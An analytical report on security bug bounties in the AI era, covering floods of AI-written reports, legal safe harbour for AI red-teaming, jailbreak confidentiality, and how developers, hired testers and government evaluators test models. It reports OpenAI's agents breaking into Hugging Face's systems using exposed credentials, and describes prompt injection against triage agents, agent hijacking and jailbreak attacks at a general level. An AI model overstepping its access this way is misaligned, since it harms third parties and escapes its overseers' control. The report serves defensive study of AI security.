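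The system also reads text from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. A report could contain instructions to raise the report's severity rating or approve a bounty. Elastic therefore does not let the agent contact researchers or take any other outside action directly.

HackerOne has some evidence that its measures help. In October it triaged about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, roughly keeping pace with incoming reports, and it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. But it hired more staff and introduced several measures in the same period, so the figures do not show how much automation contributed.

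The same flaw can be reported several days in a row, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Immunefi has introduced a tool that can warn researchers of a duplicate before they submit. This places little burden on newcomers and could save them from writing a report that earns nothing, but the tool is too new to have results. A developer would have to design such warnings carefully, because someone could submit guesses to learn which reported flaws remain unrepaired.

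Firedancer is a program for running part of the Solana cryptocurrency network. Since October, researchers have had to destroy one SOL, the network's currency, for each Firedancer report they want considered for a bounty, even if it proves to be a duplicate. A fee like this makes reports more expensive to send, so researchers need a better chance of payment to break even. For example, if an unchecked report costs $5 and the reward is $6,500, a $100 fee raises the chance needed from one in 1,300 to about one in 62.

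The same fee would also discourage honest reports of minor flaws. Someone with a 50% chance of earning $200 would gain nothing on average after paying it, and newcomers are worse than experts at judging their chances. A refundable deposit would be easier on reporters, but a developer that kept the deposits from failed reports would profit by rejecting them. Destroying the money avoids that conflict of interest. No published evidence yet shows that Firedancer's fee has improved the reports it receives.

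Many programmes ask for a proof of concept, and OpenAI pays 15% extra for a good one. GitHub's *Raising the bar* advises newcomers to build a working demonstration before they submit. A demonstration used to be evidence of effort, but Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that producing one is now "just a prompt or two". Staff can still run it to check whether the described behaviour occurs, but that doesn't establish whether the behaviour matters for security. Anthropic supplied demonstrations with its findings for curl, and most of the findings were still ordinary bugs.

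Google's experience suggests that asking for proof is not enough to prevent invalid reports. Earlier in 2026, according to Clubic, its open-source programme began requiring researchers either to reproduce a flaw through Google's OSS-Fuzz testing service or to supply a fix the project had already accepted. Most automated reports were still invalid when Google froze part of the programme in October.

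The remaining option is to pay less or nothing. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, told Computer Weekly that programmes should "reduce the bounty to reduce the incentive". Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bounties at Microsoft, pointed out that any payment can be enough to attract cheap AI labour. Her point suggests that a moderate cut could drive away experts while cheap AI reports keep coming. At a $500 reward, a report that costs $5 to produce still needs only a 1% chance of payment to break even, while an expert may no longer find a week's search worthwhile.

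Intel ended its cash rewards in September 2026, and HackerOne suspended submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, after which Node.js stopped paying for reports. These cuts hurt people who rely on the income, including newcomers trying to make a living from finding bugs. Stenberg also considered it a luxury to be able to pay experts to spend time on curl.

The curl project's experience does not clearly show whether ending a bounty works. The share of valid reports recovered within three months, but Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools and says many other projects saw the same improvement. The number of reports grew even without payment, so money cannot be the only reason people send them. Google's programme, which still paid, was receiving mostly invalid reports when invented flaws had almost disappeared from reports to curl. However, if Google counts ordinary bugs as invalid, most of curl's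 reports would also be invalid by that standard.

### AI developers' own programmes

Google is the clearest example of an AI developer under the same strain. It has frozen part of its open-source bounty programme and now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. However, the frozen programme covers ordinary open-source software, and the duplicate figure does not separate reports about Google's AI products from the rest.

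OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little to show how well they are coping with reports. Anthropic's rules allow it to close false or theoretical reports from AI tools, so it probably receives some, but it doesn't say how many. OpenAI's Bugcrowd page shows how many reports it has rewarded, about 17 a month in the year to March 2026. If 25% of submissions were valid, that would imply about 70 submissions a month, and if 5% were, about 340. If each report took an hour to check, 340 a month would occupy about two full-time staff, which OpenAI could easily afford but which would overwhelm a volunteer project.

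Meta paid for about 6% of the reports it received in 2024, across all its products, and its programme continued, so a low rate of paid reports need not mean a crisis. Outsiders could tell whether AI tools had made a developer's position worse only if the developer published several years of figures on how many reports it received, how many were valid and how long they took to check.

These figures mostly concern software flaws. Sprague says that valid reports about AI systems have risen by 222%, but that figure covers every company with an AI product on HackerOne and doesn't separate faults in code from faults in a model's behaviour. Reports about behaviour could take even more work to check, since they can require repeated trials and expert judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI limit that work by admitting only vetted applicants to their bounties for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's public Safety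 programme has no such restriction, so large numbers of AI-written reports about hijacked agents would reach its staff or Bugcrowd's.

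## Legal protection, confidentiality and publication

Someone who tests an AI product without the developer's permission risks a lawsuit, prosecution and the loss of their account. A bounty programme reduces these risks, but only for the systems and methods its rules cover. In return, the researcher usually has to keep the finding secret until the developer agrees to publication.

### What a researcher risks without permission

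*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) discusses two American laws that a developer could use against a researcher. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Many violations are also crimes. Breaking into a stranger's account would plainly violate the Act, but it is less clear whether a jailbreak would, because the researcher has a valid account and only sends text to the model.

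The other law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A violation can be a crime if the person acts wilfully and for "private financial gain", which might include seeking a bounty. Security researchers requested an exemption because the section obstructed their work, and others have since requested one for research on bias in generative AI.

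The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and the policy defines this research as testing for security flaws, so research on harmful output may not be covered. Producing some kinds of material, particularly images and video, can be illegal whatever the purpose.

Researchers can also lose their accounts, because developers' terms of service generally forbid jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced other people's work. Suspensions without refunds can cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Suspension is worse for bounty hunters who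 use Claude or Codex to examine other companies' software, because they also lose their tools.

### What the safe-harbour clauses cover

Under OpenAI's late-2025 security rules, researchers are "authorized to perform testing in compliance with this policy". This wording helps protect researchers because liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on authorisation. The rules also override any conflicting agreement, so OpenAI could not easily argue that a permitted test broke its terms of service.

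Anthropic's May 2026 policy gives researchers less certainty. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against someone who, "in our sole determination", makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. In a dispute, the company that might sue would therefore also decide whether the researcher qualified for protection. But Anthropic generally presumes good faith if researchers keep to its guidelines, so it seems unlikely to refuse protection arbitrarily.

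| Question | OpenAI, late 2025 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy authorise testing? | Yes, if the researcher follows the rules | It promises no legal action but does not use the word |
| What if it conflicts with the terms of service? | The bounty policy takes precedence | Not addressed |
| Does safe harbour cover jailbreak research? | Yes, although the programme does not pay for it | Jailbreaks are out of scope; researchers can report them by email |
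| When may the researcher publish? | After OpenAI gives permission, which it aims to do within 90 days | After written confirmation from Anthropic, with no stated deadline |

A developer's promise binds only that developer, and only if the researcher follows the rules. Hacktron therefore had little protection for much of its attack on OpenAI. It took over the server of OpenAI's forum, which the rules excluded, and entered employees' accounts, although the late-2025 version of the rules told researchers to use only their own. OpenAI also could not waive any claim by Discourse, which hosts the forum. OpenAI paid the researchers anyway, but another team that went as far could not count on the same response.

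### The case for wider protection

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security research, such as tests for unauthorised account access, and left out research on jailbreaks and harmful output. Only Google and Inflection gave users a justification when they enforced their usage policies. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

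They argue that this uncertainty distorts research. Some people study milder attacks than they otherwise would, or share findings only with close contacts. Many work on Meta's Llama models because they can download and test them without an account. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test.

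The evidence for these effects comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from more protection. The authors withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check them. However, the discussions left out anyone the risks had deterred completely, so they could understate the problem.

The paper proposes two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would treat good-faith research as authorised, make no claim under Section 1201, waive conflicting terms of service, and speak up for the researcher if someone else sued. The developer would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal, and restore accounts suspended by mistake.

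One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer this well for lawsuits. Protection would depend on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who stole data or ignored the disclosure rules would have none. The objection is stronger for account suspensions, because a developer may need to suspend an attacker at once and the same prompt could come from an attacker or a researcher. They suggest that universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of their access. This should work for academics but could leave out the independent bug hunters that bounty programmes depend on.

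*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for sending a report to everyone a flaw affects. A standard report could state the model version, the exact prompts and how often the behaviour appeared, which would make it much easier for triage staff to reproduce the behaviour.

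### What has changed since

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, and its late-2025 rules still protect "model issues research". Other developers made slow progress. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

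In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard text called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers against third-party claims. These commitments closely match the proposed legal safe harbour, but they include no specific promise to keep accounts open and apply only to systems the company owns or controls.

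HackerOne says the text covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures and is in line with recommendations in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, among other documents. It also says that a company should not withdraw protection retroactively or decide alone whether research was in good faith. Adopting the text doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can protect jailbreak research without paying for it.

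Johnson (2026) notes in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the framework is voluntary. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy has a blank entry for the AI version. The record could be incomplete, but Anthropic's "sole determination" wording is hard to reconcile with HackerOne's advice.

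Disclose.io, whose template OpenAI used for its bounty policy, examined ten bills on advanced AI, four of them already law, in seven American states. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reports that none of the bills makes researchers liable or contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an advanced model.

Disclose.io infers that a legal duty to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks poses an indirect risk to researchers who use AI tools, because it gives developers another reason to refuse ambiguous security requests, even from people with permission to test the target. Connecticut's law reduces this problem by defining a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, which excludes authorised tests. But it doesn't prohibit developers from treating these tests as misuse.

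### A flaw that several models share

The flaw in the image library that Hacktron used affected many companies, but the library's maintainers could repair it for everyone. No single maintainer can fix a jailbreak that works on several developers' models. Each developer has to find its own defence, and a model that people have already downloaded may never receive one. Such transfer occurred in Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, where one participant's closely related attacks worked against nine models.

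The researcher must therefore decide whom to tell. Telling only one developer leaves users of the other models exposed, but telling everyone makes the method more likely to leak. If she tells 30 organisations and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰).

Software security has ways of coordinating such cases. *FLARE-AI* describes Vultron, a formal protocol for tracking a disclosure that involves several vendors and coordinators. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests coordination centres that would label each report and send it to organisations subscribed to that label. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3. Researchers would not have to find every affected company themselves, but the centre would need to vet subscribers to limit leaks.

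The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which checks reports, removes duplicates and passes the rest to software vendors. It handles software vulnerabilities found with AI, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, but does not handle jailbreaks.

Developers could also warn each other directly. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that they need a process for disclosing significant risks and the corresponding defences. One obstacle is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Developers might need to take particular care when jointly deciding what to pay researchers, since this could look like buyers fixing a price.

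It is also unclear who should pay. A Future of Life Institute comparison of seven developers in mid-2025 lists only Anthropic as running a bounty for universal jailbreaks. If the others had learned of a jailbreak through Anthropic, they would have benefited from a search that Anthropic paid for. OpenAI now has its own prize, so someone whose technique passed both companies' tests could in theory earn $85,000.

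Confidentiality rules can make it harder for researchers to warn every company affected by a jailbreak. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks researchers to report ordinary software flaws separately to each affected AI company. But its jailbreak programme forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for its GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts and findings. As written, these rules could require a researcher to get one company's permission before warning the other. Anthropic's rules allow it to share submissions, so it could pass on the warning itself, but they do not guarantee the researcher a second reward.

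A shared fund would be fairer. Developers could contribute according to their number of users, and the fund could pay once for a technique that worked on several models. The Internet Bug Bounty did something similar for open-source software until HackerOne suspended submissions, so such a fund would need reliable contributors and enough staff to check reports.

### The dispute over confidentiality agreements

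Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may say that the programme exists and that they took part. They need permission to discuss the questions, the safeguards, the models they tested or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has resolved. OpenAI also requires an agreement for its ongoing biology programme.

Companies have good reasons to keep much of this material private. A successful report can contain detailed answers about biological weapons, and publishing the test questions would make them less useful for later rounds. A jailbreak also stays dangerous for longer than most software bugs. Publishing a bug is fairly safe once everyone has installed the fix, but a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model.

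Critics object that secrecy protects developers as well as the public. When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, it forbade researchers from publishing what they reported. In TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, Katie Moussouris called this "shortsighted" and said the public should know about flaws a company chooses not to fix. She also said the best researchers refuse such terms when payment isn't guaranteed.

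If she is right, secrecy also makes a null result less informative. In the earlier example, five experts who each had a 30% chance of succeeding would all fail about 17% of the time. If two refused to sign, the other three would all fail about 34% of the time, so the safeguards would look stronger without having improved.

The dispute has become less serious for software flaws. OpenAI now aims to allow publication within 90 days, and Parameter published its ChatGPT flaw about ten days after reporting it. In May 2026, Anthropic began letting partners in Project Glasswing, who use its Mythos model to find software flaws, share their findings responsibly with outsiders (Quartz, 2026).

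Jailbreaks rarely leave a public record comparable to that of software vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2025) excludes them from the entries it makes in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It also generally makes no entry for flaws on its own servers, but researchers who find such flaws can eventually publish them. Someone who thinks a developer wrongly rejected a jailbreak report cannot show outsiders the evidence.

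### What developers could publish safely

The case for hiding a working jailbreak does not extend to the number of people who looked for one. Anthropic has published hours, attempts and successes for several rounds without revealing how the successful attacks worked. OpenAI could do the same for its biology bounties. A useful report on each round would include:

| Information | What outsiders could judge | Precaution |
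|---|---|---|
| Applicants, invited researchers and active participants | How widely the developer searched | Do not name participants without consent |
| Total hours and attempts | How intensive the search was | Explain how staff estimated the hours |
| Full and partial successes | How often the safeguards failed | Wait until defences are in place |
| Rejected reports, grouped by reason | Whether the developer interprets its rules narrowly | Leave out prompts and answers |
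| Time to fix, and results when staff retested the attack | Whether reports led to improvements | Describe the defence only in general terms |

The developer should count unresolved jailbreaks when it reports the time to fix. Suppose it fixes six of ten jailbreaks in five days each, while the other four remain open after 100 days. Reporting an average of five days would be very misleading about the programme because that figure covers only the six that were fixed.

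These figures could help attackers slightly, for instance by showing that a universal jailbreak takes about 30 hours to find. But determined attackers probably already assume that one exists, and delaying publication would remove most of the remaining risk.

Readers can't tell from totals alone whether staff graded the reports fairly. A developer could let an independent expert sign the same confidentiality agreement and check a random sample of rejected reports. If the expert examined 50 and found no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrongly rejected reports would be about 6% (3/50). The developer could publish that result without releasing any prompts.

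## Where bounties fit among other security measures

A bounty usually comes late in the work on a product. By the time an outsider can submit a report, engineers have designed the product, staff have tested it, and the developer may have hired a firm or invited a government institute to attack it. These groups have different access and motives, so they tend to miss different flaws.

| Stage | Access | What people are paid for | What they tend to miss |
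|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Everything, before the product exists | Building the product | Flaws that appear only when finished parts interact |
| Internal testing | Source code, test systems and the designers themselves | Their time, as employees | Mistakes in assumptions they share with the designers |
| Hired testers | Whatever the contract allows, often including internal networks | Their time, under contract | Anything outside the contract |
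| Government evaluators | Prototypes and unreleased safeguards, if the developer agrees | Studying risks to national security | Ordinary flaws unrelated to those risks |
| Release | The finished product, sometimes for a few customers first | Nothing, since they are users | Flaws that normal use does not trigger |
| Monitoring | Records of real use | Noticing attacks | Attacks that resemble normal use |
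| Bounty | Usually what any customer can reach | Each accepted flaw | Systems out of scope, and flaws that seem unlikely to pay |
| Incident response | Every affected system | Containing the damage and repairing its cause | Flaws that no attacker has used yet |

The order is approximate. For example, Anthropic has run bounties on classifiers before releasing them, and hired testers may work on a product for as long as it exists.

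Secure design limits the damage from whatever the later stages miss. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes how the company tries to build systems in which several independent controls must fail together before anything catastrophic happens. If three such controls each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. This calculation works only if the failures are independent. Hacktron reached OpenAI's code because some sign-in tokens from the forum also worked on ChatGPT, so losing control of the forum weakened ChatGPT's protection too.

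Internal testers can also deal with weaknesses too small to interest a bounty hunter. Brockman asked ChatGPT to examine his personal website, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including an insecure version of a common code library. It fixed them in about an hour. Brockman thought many of the issues were probably harmless alone but might be useful to an attacker who combined them. A bounty programme would probably have paid nothing for most of them.

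### Hired testers

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) announced that SpecterOps, a security firm, would continuously simulate attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. The aims included finding vulnerabilities and improving how OpenAI detects and responds to intruders. Bounties seldom test detection and response, because they pay for a flaw whether or not the developer's staff noticed the attack.

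Sixteen months after that announcement, Hacktron found a way from the public forum to OpenAI's internal code. Continuous testing by a specialist firm had therefore left at least one serious route open. This does not mean that SpecterOps did poor work, since another company hosts the forum and the contract may not have covered it.

Hired testers can now use AI models that most bounty hunters cannot. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) lists SpecterOps among 16 companies in an OpenAI partner programme that expanded in August 2026. Partners doing defensive work use Daybreak Blue, while those breaking into a client's systems with permission can use the more closely controlled Daybreak Red. The client receives the findings but not the model. The programme has no fixed set of safeguards, so the contract determines which systems the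 testers may attack and how closely people supervise the work. Bounty hunters work under a published scope and safe harbour, which serve much the same purpose but which they cannot negotiate.

### Government evaluators

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests that two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI, ran under voluntary arrangements.

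CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent, which helped its team understand the system before they attacked the released version. The team found two new security vulnerabilities but at first thought other protections made them impossible to exploit. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

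A bounty hunter might well have given up when the vulnerabilities seemed useless, since a report without a working attack would probably have earned nothing. Government employees are paid either way and could keep going. The attack would also have been awkward to submit under OpenAI's current rules, because it combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking and its success rate was almost exactly at the Safety programme's 50% threshold.

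UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It switched off account bans and could disable other protections so that the testers could attack one part of the safeguards at a time.

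This access can reveal weaknesses that a test of the whole system would miss. Suppose two independent filters each stop 90% of attacks, so 1% get through both. An outsider would see the same result if one filter stopped 99% and the other did nothing. The second system is much more fragile, because an attacker only has to defeat one filter.

UK AISI and OpenAI's teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes, some led to corrections in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some required additional training for classifiers. A bounty that pays only for discrete fixes would be poorly suited to reports that require more training.

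The same access makes the results harder to apply to real attackers. OpenAI says UK AISI found some failures that would have been much harder to find without that access. Towards the end of testing, developing a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before completing one. OpenAI also says UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the company whose product was tested, without attack success rates for the start and end of testing.

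### OpenAI's security drive and the Defense Factory

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI put many of its engineers to work on security. Reports agree that a quarter were involved, but differ on which engineers and how much of their time. India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* says the company assigned a quarter of its product engineers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, citing one unnamed person, says an executive reassigned a quarter of the "production engineers" in August. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* says OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time, which would be a much smaller commitment.

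OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* gives the total as more than 250 people from its security, product and research teams, working across more than 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The drive then grew into what OpenAI calls its Defense Factory, a continuous operation in which AI agents do most of the routine work and people review important changes. It has five stages:

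1. Agents list the company's systems and connect each one to its code and owner.
2. They search those systems for possible vulnerabilities. Reports from outside join the list at this point.
3. They try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the software.
4. They assign confirmed flaws to the team responsible.
5. They prepare and test a repair, and people review it before release. Someone then has to check that the repair works in the live system.

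Agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates, and OpenAI reproduced 19.5% by running the software. Even a company that can read all its own code therefore starts with a list made up mostly of duplicates and findings it has not reproduced. Some of the unreproduced findings may still be real, because early tests often failed for lack of the right software or settings. After validation, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, so engineers could trust almost all the findings they received.

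OpenAI also found that some repairs engineers had added to the code had not reached all its running systems. A bounty can help here because outsiders attack the live service, where they can find flaws that have been repaired only in the code.

The 0.81% gives no idea of how many flaws the agents missed. Bounty reports can help a developer estimate this, including reports that duplicate its own findings and earn nothing. Suppose staff find 80 flaws, outsiders find 20, and 16 are on both lists. Staff have found 80% of the outsiders' flaws, so if the two searches are independent, they have probably found about 80% of all the flaws:

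total flaws ≈ (80 × 20) / 16 = 100

Together, staff and outsiders know of 84 flaws, which leaves about 16 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find and both groups increasingly use the same AI models.

Parameter, which is outside OpenAI, reported a critical ChatGPT flaw about two months after the reassignment that The Indian Express describes. OpenAI's staff may not have examined that part of the product yet, but the case supports OpenAI's position, reported by Pogorelec, that the bounty complements the Defense Factory.

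### Cathedral and Hacktron

On 2 November 2026, the day it raised its bounty rewards, OpenAI said it was planning another internal security drive with Cathedral Systems, a security company. Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's own teams, using its models, to look for weaknesses and, according to India TV News, check whether fixes work. The arrangement should bring in people who do not share the staff's assumptions and give them more help and access than a bounty hunter would have.

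Hacktron has made a similar move from bounty hunter to partner. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, its chief executive, Zhang, says OpenAI has announced a partnership in which Hacktron's researchers will work with OpenAI's engineers to investigate vulnerabilities. The researchers will prioritise connections with third-party services and have broader access to OpenAI's models through Daybreak Red. Zhang's short post is undated but was online by 7 November 2026. It does not mention a fee, the length of the contract or whether Hacktron may publish its findings.

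The choice of third-party connections makes sense because Hacktron's July attack went through a forum that OpenAI's bounty excluded. A contract can specify in advance which systems the researchers may test, and OpenAI can ask suppliers to permit that testing, which would be impractical for every member of the public. The partnership also suggests that a bounty can work as a long job trial, since Hacktron had already demonstrated its ability on OpenAI's systems for $6,500.

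### Bounty results as evidence in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic also uses bounties to test protections under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it develops and releases increasingly capable models. The policy includes a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. In 2025, Anthropic invited researchers to attack the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it said were among the protections meant to help it meet the ASL-3 standard for releasing a model. The bounty was part of several months of testing those protections. Anthropic's continuing programme tests released systems that have the same level of protection.

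The case for releasing a model with these safeguards depends on roughly four claims:

- The classifiers recognise the questions and answers that would be most useful for making a weapon.
- Few people have the skill and time to find a technique that defeats the classifiers.
- Anthropic would notice and stop someone who found one before they could do much with it.
- Nobody can get hold of the model without its classifiers, for instance by stealing it.

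A bounty tests the second claim directly, although a success reveals more than a null result does.

A continuing bounty can also provide evidence for the third claim, since Anthropic can use it to test its monitoring and record how long each jailbreak takes to fix. Suppose researchers report a new universal jailbreak every 60 days on average, and Anthropic fixes each in five days. The safeguards would have a known weakness about 8% of the time. That might be acceptable if monitoring caught most attempts to use the jailbreaks, even if researchers kept finding new ones. The 8% is a minimum, because attackers may have known about a jailbreak before anyone reported it.

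The evidence for the first claim is narrower because the continuing programme covers only biological threats. A year without a successful report would therefore be little evidence about chemical weapons. The bounty provides no evidence for the fourth claim, because a thief could run the stolen model without the classifiers.

Outsiders see less of the evidence than Anthropic does, because the company judges the answers itself and keeps the details confidential. Its bounty rules also set no pass mark, such as 2,000 hours of expert effort without a universal jailbreak. A company that wants to release a model has an interest in reading an unclear result favourably, so the evidence would be more convincing if the company set a threshold before the search began. Tests by a body that doesn't profit from the release, such as UK AISI, would also make the evidence more convincing.

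### What bounties leave uncovered

The main gap in what bounties cover is the work inside the company. ITPro reports that a flaw must be in an active product to qualify for OpenAI's Safety programme. Members of the public cannot examine unreleased models, training runs or the environments where staff test models for dangerous abilities, and the developer would not want to give hundreds of strangers access to them.

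In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models got further into Hugging Face's systems by using exposed credentials and a series of vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*. A bounty hunter might have found one of those vulnerabilities. But Brockman describes the mistake as underestimating what OpenAI's models could do, and nobody outside the company could have reported that. The response also went well beyond a patch, as OpenAI slowed its research and greatly increased its monitoring of agents, according to Cybersecurity Dive's account of an August talk by OpenAI staff.

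Bounties also do little to protect against insiders. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a former OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Former employees told The Indian Express that staff had warned for years about weak internal controls. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against both insiders and outside attackers. Outsiders could not have seen this problem, and a bounty would not have helped the employees who did, because they needed managers to listen to them.

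Some harms are visible to everyone but have no discrete fix. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to people who make spelling mistakes. A researcher would need thousands of conversations to show the difference. The remedy would probably be more training, which OpenAI would regard as a general product improvement, so it would not pay a bounty for the finding. A grant suits this kind of work better because it pays for the investigation whatever the result. By March 2025, OpenAI had funded 28 projects from more than 1,000 applications to its cybersecurity grant programme. It was seeking proposals on subjects including agent security, and offering smaller grants as credit for using its models.

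### Bounties, staff or hired testers

For a company of OpenAI's size, rewards are a very small part of the cost of security. The 208 or so reports OpenAI rewarded in the year to March would have cost about $123,000 at its average payment in early 2026. OpenAI's playbook recommends a six-week plan for a company starting its own security drive. If 250 people worked full-time for those six weeks at an illustrative $100 an hour, their time would cost $6 million, almost 50 times as much as the rewards. OpenAI's own drive may have been shorter or longer, and it included repairing flaws as well as finding them.

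Ending the bounty would therefore free little money. The $123,000 would pay one engineer for about seven months at the same rate. Even if the higher rewards of November 2026 quadrupled the total, it would pay only two and a half engineers for a year. Staff time for checking reports and repairing flaws is scarcer than money, and the bounty and the company's own searches both draw on it.

One view is that a bounty works only if the developer can fix the flaws that researchers report. When OpenAI announced new repair tools in June 2026, it said that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone", according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. In March, for example, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty because researchers were finding flaws faster than open-source maintainers could repair them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered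 Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026).

If a developer can repair 40 flaws a month, but its staff find 35 and its bounty brings in another 15, the backlog grows by ten a month. Spending more on rewards would lengthen the list without making users safer, unless the new reports were more serious than the flaws already on it. The developer would do better to hire an engineer who can repair ten more flaws a month.

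A bug report can be useful even before a full repair, because a developer can sometimes switch off a feature or narrow a permission within hours and rewrite the faulty code later. But a backlog of unrepaired bugs has become more dangerous. The Hacker News quotes the security researcher Himanshu Anand on a case in which ten unrelated people find the same bug within six weeks. At that rate, about seven more people would find it during a 30-day delay. If each had a 5% chance of being an attacker, the chance that at least one was would be about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷).

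AI tools may help teams repair more flaws. According to OpenAI's playbook, the payment company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days using agents that found, checked and patched them while people reviewed the changes. OpenAI now sells similar help. *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a tool that can check incoming bounty reports and later test whether a patch blocks the attack. These examples come from a company with products to sell. A fast patch can also break something else, and OpenAI had to withdraw 0.53% of the fixes in its own programme.

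For most developers, the sensible order is to build enough repair capacity, then search with their own staff and tools, and then open a bounty. Suppose a product has 100 flaws and an internal search costing $5,000 would find 60 of them. If outsiders would otherwise have reported all 60 at $600 each, the search saves a net $31,000, plus the time spent checking duplicates. Hired testers are worth adding when the developer needs a particular system examined by a particular date, especially before release or on an internal network. The bounty can then focus on the remaining flaws, which will be harder to find, so the developer should expect to pay more for each one.
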